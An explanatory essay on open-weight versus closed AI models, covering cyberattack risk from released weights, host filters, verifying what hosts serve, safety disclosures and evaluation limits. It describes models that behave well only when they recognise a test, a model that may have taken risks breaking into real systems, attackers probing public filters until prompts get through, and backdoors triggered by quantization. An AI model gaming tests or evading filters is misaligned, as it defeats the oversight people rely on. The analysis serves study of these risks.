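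### Delaying the weights

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two-week delay before it published the model's weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity. It acknowledged it couldn't control how people used or changed the model after release.

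Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws, but fixing them often takes longer because someone has to write and test each fix and users have to install it. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked because many users were still waiting for fixes that were already public.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders more time. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. These organisations had the model for nearly five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, about ten times as long as Z.ai's delay. But Anthropic couldn't have guaranteed that head start, because another developer could have published a comparable model at any time.

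*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could make a delay more useful by waiting until most users have installed fixes for the flaws its partners found.

### Filters for hosts

A developer can publish a filter along with its model, or a host can add someone else's. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a separate open model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Such filters suit a hospital or school that wants to offer an open model to the public and has no reason to remove them.

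The strongest open models are too large for most people's computers, so most people have to use them through a host, whose filters can also stop some malicious users. A criminal who rents access to GLM-5.3 may have prompts blocked and lose the account. But they can look for a host with weaker rules, or rent hardware and load the weights themselves. If the filter is public, an attacker can also test prompts on a private copy of it until one gets through, without alerting anyone.

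### How closed developers lose control

Developers of closed models can ban only the accounts they know about. A reseller can open accounts, often under false names, and sell access to people the developer would have turned away. If the developer closes one account, the buyers can move to another. Resold access still passes through the developer's filters and monitoring, so it is less useful to an attacker than a private copy of a model.

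Monitoring often detects misuse only after it has begun. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two cases, including a cyber-espionage campaign, in which Anthropic documented attackers using its closed models. Saxe expects open models to give attackers similar semi-autonomous help, so that they could manage teams of hacking agents without a developer watching.

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do everything with them that anyone can do with an open model's, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Something similar happened in 2023. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Today's largest models can exceed a terabyte, which makes them harder to copy unnoticed. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study of AI companies' voluntary commitments in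 which the companies did worst on securing their weights.

### Has open release caused serious harm?

The clearest case involves image generators rather than language models. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Developers of either kind of open model can't filter what a private copy produces or ban the person using it.

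The evidence on cyberattacks is less clear. On 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues warned that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they noted that defenders could benefit too. In early October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert replied to such warnings that there was little public evidence of much change. He also argued that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

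Both claims can be true, because the first is about ability and the second is about harm. Even if a model can build an attack on Firefox, someone still has to put the attack on a website and lure victims there. A month is also a short time to judge harm, because attackers need time to adopt a model, victims may not notice a break-in for weeks, and investigators may never learn which model the attackers used.

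Later in October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert also doubted that "fine" was the right word for what will be an expensive change in how companies maintain software.

The surge in disclosures is weak evidence against open models. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), researchers used the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol to find the most serious flaws, two in the web programming language PHP. One could let an attacker take over the computer behind any website running an unpatched version. The researchers were trying to get the flaws fixed, but their work may still have helped attackers, because news of the PHP fix got out more than six hours early. One team had found the flaw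 independently on the night it first heard that something was coming.

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that in early November British officials described a surge in newly found flaws but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are consistent if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses, as the NCSC describes.

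*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software frameworks designed for testing an organisation's own defences. The frameworks let AI agents search a network exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and keep going at little cost. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

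The NCSC attributed the lower cost largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not say how many attacks involved each. The rise began shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of it was due to the model rather than to better attack software or resold access to closed models. Axios says an earlier attack on Taiwan's government involved open-source AI agents, but such agents can run on closed models, so the attack may not have used an open model.

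The NCSC's findings support part of each side's case. Attacks increased, partly because of open models. But the agency saw no new kind of weakness, thought ordinary security practices could have prevented nearly everything it saw, and found the attacks easy to detect. This is closer to Lambert's acceleration than to a collapse of public infrastructure, although the agency warned that future frameworks could be harder to detect.

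Counts of known incidents probably understate the share of attacks that use open models, because nobody keeps central records of what private copies do. Suppose investigators can identify the model in half of the attacks that use closed models but in only one in 20 of those that use open ones. If they had identified ten closed-model attacks and two open-model attacks, the real totals would be about 20 and 40. The lack of public evidence that Lambert cites is therefore still some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker than it would be if investigators could easily trace attacks to open models.

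### What open release is good for

People who run an open model themselves can keep their data private, which matters for medical records or the log of a security breach. Their data is less protected when another company hosts the model for them. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, mention an investigation that found several hosts were breaking their promise to delete customers' data, after which the marketplace OpenRouter removed 125 such listings.

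Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally and how well its protections resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could do this. Open models can also help researchers who study attacks. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge told Hall that academics find it much harder to get special access from closed developers if they study offensive abilities than if they study defence.

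Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach after closed models refused to help. Attackers can use the same model, so whether defenders gain more depends on how quickly they can find and fix flaws. Martin cites a senior NCSC official who expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

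Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, Newsroom America reported in October 2026. A closed developer decides who can use its model and for what, and a government can pressure it to change those decisions. A downloaded model gives its owner some independence from both, though running the largest models takes expensive hardware and few organisations can afford to train one.

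### The dispute over policy

The best-known opponents in the American debate over open models are Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more of them, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Both have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and would gain customers if more companies ran their own. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers choose a cheaper open one.

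Other companies have similar interests. Three days after Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced cyber skills. Lambert thinks that Chinese developers use open releases as marketing, and that Z.ai timed GLM-5.2 to benefit from Anthropic's reputation for hostility to open science. Companies with such interests can still be right, but their interests make evidence from government testers more valuable. CAISI's assessment supports Anthropic, at least on GLM-5.3's ability.

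Critics argue that restrictions come too late. Uren (2026) argued this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. He also objected to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

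This is a strong argument against expecting restrictions to keep an ability from attackers permanently, but a weaker one against using them to buy time. Attackers could not use GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws that defenders had already fixed during Mythos Preview's head start. The value of a delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before another developer publishes an equally capable model.

Rules could also cover the software built around the models. Foerster thinks much of the danger comes from this software, because an agent that can run code and open files can do far more than a chatbot that answers questions. The NCSC's account of attack frameworks supports this view. But much of the software is also free to download, so regulating it would raise many of the same problems.

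In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A rule that stopped American companies from publishing weights would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, and it would not cover the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models. It could delay the spread of a dangerous ability only if an American company would otherwise have been the first to publish a model with that ability.

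## What can users and outsiders verify about a model?

Developers can't recall published weights, but this also lets anyone test exactly the model that someone else tested. Customers of a closed service may learn that the model has changed only because its answers have got worse. Outsiders still can't verify everything about an open model, because hosts run the weights in ways that change the results, and developers often publish them without the training data or safety tests.

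### Changes inside a closed service

In August and September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the systems that run the models:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, the service sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long prompts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
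- **Corrupted output.** A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer could contain a Thai word.
- **Token selection.** New code exposed a hidden fault that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual feedback. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

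Faults that affect few requests are hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose a service gets 80% of questions right and a fault makes every affected answer wrong. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the score falls to 79.4%, and a tester would need roughly 30,000 questions before the fault appeared and another 30,000 after to distinguish the drop from chance. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls to 67%, and about 90 questions each time would be enough.

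Heavy users are still likely to run into a rare fault. If it affects 0.8% of requests at random, someone who sends 100 requests has a 55% chance of getting at least one bad answer. The 2025 routing fault reached about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some got many bad answers because the service tended to send their follow-up messages to the same server.

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new hidden instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had announced the lower default inside the product. Fortune (2026) reported that several users cancelled their subscriptions and that an AMD executive called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". None of these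 changes affected the API, so a benchmark run through the API would not have shown the decline.

Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand. Outsiders can't check this, although both accounts include detailed admissions of embarrassing mistakes. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed developers could make research on their models more reliable by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available and assuring users that those versions won't change. They knew of no developer that did all three.

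### Same weights, different results

Identical copies of an open model can give different answers when run on different inference engines, the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five popular engines and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts, precision and graphics card the same and had every engine choose the most probable token at each step. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scores, in percentage points.

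| Open model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 |

One engine, Ollama, accounts for most of the two largest gaps. On the mathematics test, the DeepSeek model scored 62% with Ollama and between 74% and 78% with everything else. On the science test, its answers averaged over 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with the reference program, so it was doing much less reasoning.

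Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which users can correct, and partly to rounding. Engines can add the same numbers in different orders, and because computers round as they go, the totals differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text. Changing the engine also changed the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks by 8.9 percentage points. The 35,000 research papers the team examined rarely name the engine.

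A model's score also depends on the prompt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three tests, within three points of each of the four other models in the comparison. Leaving out the prompt would therefore have changed the score more than switching from GLM-5.2 to a leading closed model.

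### Quantization and the choice of host

Quantization saves memory by rounding the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and at four bits it takes up 50. But four bits can represent only 16 different values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Practical methods set the spacing separately for small groups of weights, which keeps most of the errors small.

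Low precision doesn't always mean a host has degraded the model. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version itself, and confirmed that it matched Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. But *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized files in public registries that don't work at all, and cites research in which quantizing a model triggered malicious behaviour that someone had planted in it.

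Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts in August. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, then gives each host the same three tests: using tools, answering very hard academic questions, and reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents. The results varied by model:

- Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning. The most restrictive scored half as much as the reference, or less, on the hard questions.
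- Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on using tools, compared with 37% for the reference, because hosts process the model's tool requests differently.
- Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

The overall index averages the three tests, so it can hide a serious weakness. A host that matched the reference on two tests but scored 22% instead of 37% on tools would still get 86% overall, despite being a poor choice for running an agent. The tests also favour difficult questions, so differences in everyday use may be smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives every result a date, because hosts can change their setup at any time.

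### Is the host running the right model?

A host might get poor results because it has a strict output limit, or because it is running something other than what it advertises. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes hosts that could quantize a model without telling customers, use an altered copy some of the time, or run a different model under the requested name.

Customers can look for signs of this in the answers. Suppose that a host substitutes another model on a share *ε* of requests, and that each substituted answer gives it away with probability *q*. To keep the chance of missing the substitution down to *δ*, a tester needs about

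*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

requests, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). If the host substitutes 10% of requests and a fifth of those answers give it away, 150 requests are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. If only one in 20 gives it away, the tester needs 600. How often a lower-precision copy of the right model gives itself away depends on both the model and the questions.

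*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a cheaper check that allows for legitimate differences between hosts. It takes 200 requests and less than $0.16 in API charges. When a host substituted another model on 10% of requests, the check detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time.

A host flagged by such a check is worth investigating, but the flag doesn't prove that it cheated. If one host in 20 cheated, and the check caught 69% of cheats and flagged 6.9% of honest hosts, about two-thirds of the flagged hosts would be honest. A cheating host could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the right model, so testers should use prompts that resemble their normal work.

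Moonshot has released its own tool for checking hosts. It writes in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it learned "the hard way" that publishing a model isn't enough. API-TAIL and Artificial Analysis' index both compare a host's results with those from an independent run of the model it claims to serve. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model because they have no copy of it to run.

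### Problems with running a model oneself

Running a model on one's own hardware removes the doubt about the host but brings other problems. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 5,302 user reports filed with the developers of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and identified 705 genuine failures. The program crashed in 61% of these. In 34% it ran but worked incorrectly, for example by repeating itself endlessly. In the rest it froze or ran badly.

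The team attributed 46% of the failures to the user's software and hardware environment, such as incompatible versions of two programs, and 25% to the user's settings. The causes were similar across all three families. Incorrect output often came from faults in the tokenizer or other text processing, and a user could easily mistake these faults for a weakness of the model.

These percentages describe what people reported, not how often open models fail. Someone whose program crashes is more likely to file a report than someone who gets a wrong date. Nearly two-thirds of the failures involved Qwen. The data end in April 2025, so newer software may have fixed many of the failures.

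### What developers disclose

Users can't test for most dangerous abilities themselves, so they depend on what developers publish. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. A system card, also called a model card, describes a particular model and the tests its developer ran on it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. These are the overall grades and three of the six subject grades:

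| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

The companies best known for closed models lead, but xAI's failing grade shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee good safety practice. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which make some of the strongest open models, had not published a safety framework, so a company can release its weights without being open about safety.

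Besides disclosure, the grades cover matters such as military use and how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is very hard to do if it publishes its weights. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest overall scores, although Z.ai is only just ahead of Alibaba. Answering may raise a company's grade, or more careful companies may be more willing to answer.

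Publishing a framework doesn't bind a company to it. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some frameworks also lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who can stop a release.

System cards and other release documents can leave large gaps. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on benchmarks of cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Two months later, Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3, so a developer's disclosure can change from one release to the next.

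### What open weights leave out

Michaelov and colleagues set out what researchers can conclude from each kind of model:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how well it does it | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare it with another model | Only if the version stays fixed and the software around it is known | Enough |
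| Explain its internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may require the data or training code |

GLM-5.2 shows the advantage of open weights. CAISI could download it and run the safety tests that Z.ai hadn't reported.

Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights what data the developer trained it on. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Sharma, Tuli and Badam, 2025) points out that DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and a detailed technical report, but not the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Outsiders therefore can't search the data for benchmark questions or trace a political slant to particular documents. They also can't tell from the weights which safety tests the developer ran, if any.

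### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Invented company names, unusually tidy files or an obvious opportunity to cheat can reveal that a task is artificial. Models may also have learned about well-known tests from their training data.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *b* of real situations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does in a share *r* of tests. Evaluators will then measure a misbehaviour rate of

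*b* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, except when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate is only 1%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this, because the model will recognise the same share of them.

The error can also go in the other direction, since a model may take more risks when it thinks nothing is real. Claude Mythos 5 may have done so when it broke into real systems. Anthropic's newer models did better in later tests, but they recognised that the tests were simulated, so the results don't show how they would behave if they believed the systems were real.

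Evaluators can look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more like real work and check whether small clues change the model's behaviour. If the model is open, any researcher can also study its internal calculations during a test.

### Who runs the tests?

Many evaluators have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the US government and compares American models with Chinese ones. Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a competitor's model. Google built the FACTS tests, and its own models scored highest on them. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it benefits if its tool shows that other hosts run them badly. The Future of Life Institute aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so low grades support its case for action.

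An evaluator can influence the outcome without falsifying anything, simply by choosing the tests and settings. CAISI's refusal tests, for example, used filters only on the American models. An appendix explains this choice, but a reader who sees only the headline result could mistake a comparison of whole systems for a comparison of models.

Results that go against an evaluator's interest are more convincing. For example, CAISI reported that no publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2 and that the model's science and mathematics scores were close to those of leading American models. Agreement between rivals is weaker evidence if both benefit from the same answer. Z.ai, which was promoting GLM-5.3, and Anthropic, which was warning about it, both described the model as very good at cyberattacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported a similar finding, which is stronger evidence because the institute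 doesn't sell a competing model.

### Reviews that are already out of date

Sharma and colleagues' review, published in August 2025, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 and describes both as state-of-the-art. It used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, by then 15 months old, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI and DeepSeek had both released dedicated reasoning models in January 2025. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that the leading models can handle grows about 18-fold in 15 months.

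The review finds GPT-4o safer, less prone to hallucination and better with long documents, and DeepSeek-V3 cheaper and better at mathematics. It recommends GPT-4o for medical and legal advice, although OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to that model four months earlier. It generalizes about closed and open models from one of each, so differences between the two companies could explain much of what it found. One of its authors is a product manager at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models.

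The review's claim that DeepSeek-V3 struggled with more than about 20,000 tokens shows how quickly findings about a model's abilities become outdated. Artificial Analysis now routinely tests companies that host open models on questions of about 100,000 tokens. The review's points about the missing training data and the difficulty of reproducing results on closed models have remained relevant for longer because they don't depend on how capable the models are.

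Broad reviews are especially likely to be out of date because they take so long to write. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers fields from history to electrical engineering in more than 200 pages. Its 22 November 2025 edition still profiles the Claude 3, Gemini 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families, although Claude 4.5 Haiku was already available.

Even evaluations published soon after a model's release quickly become outdated. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 37 days later. The Future of Life Institute's grades predate GLM-5.3 and every closed model in the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families. To judge whether a finding is current, readers need to know which version the evaluators tested and when, not only the publication date.
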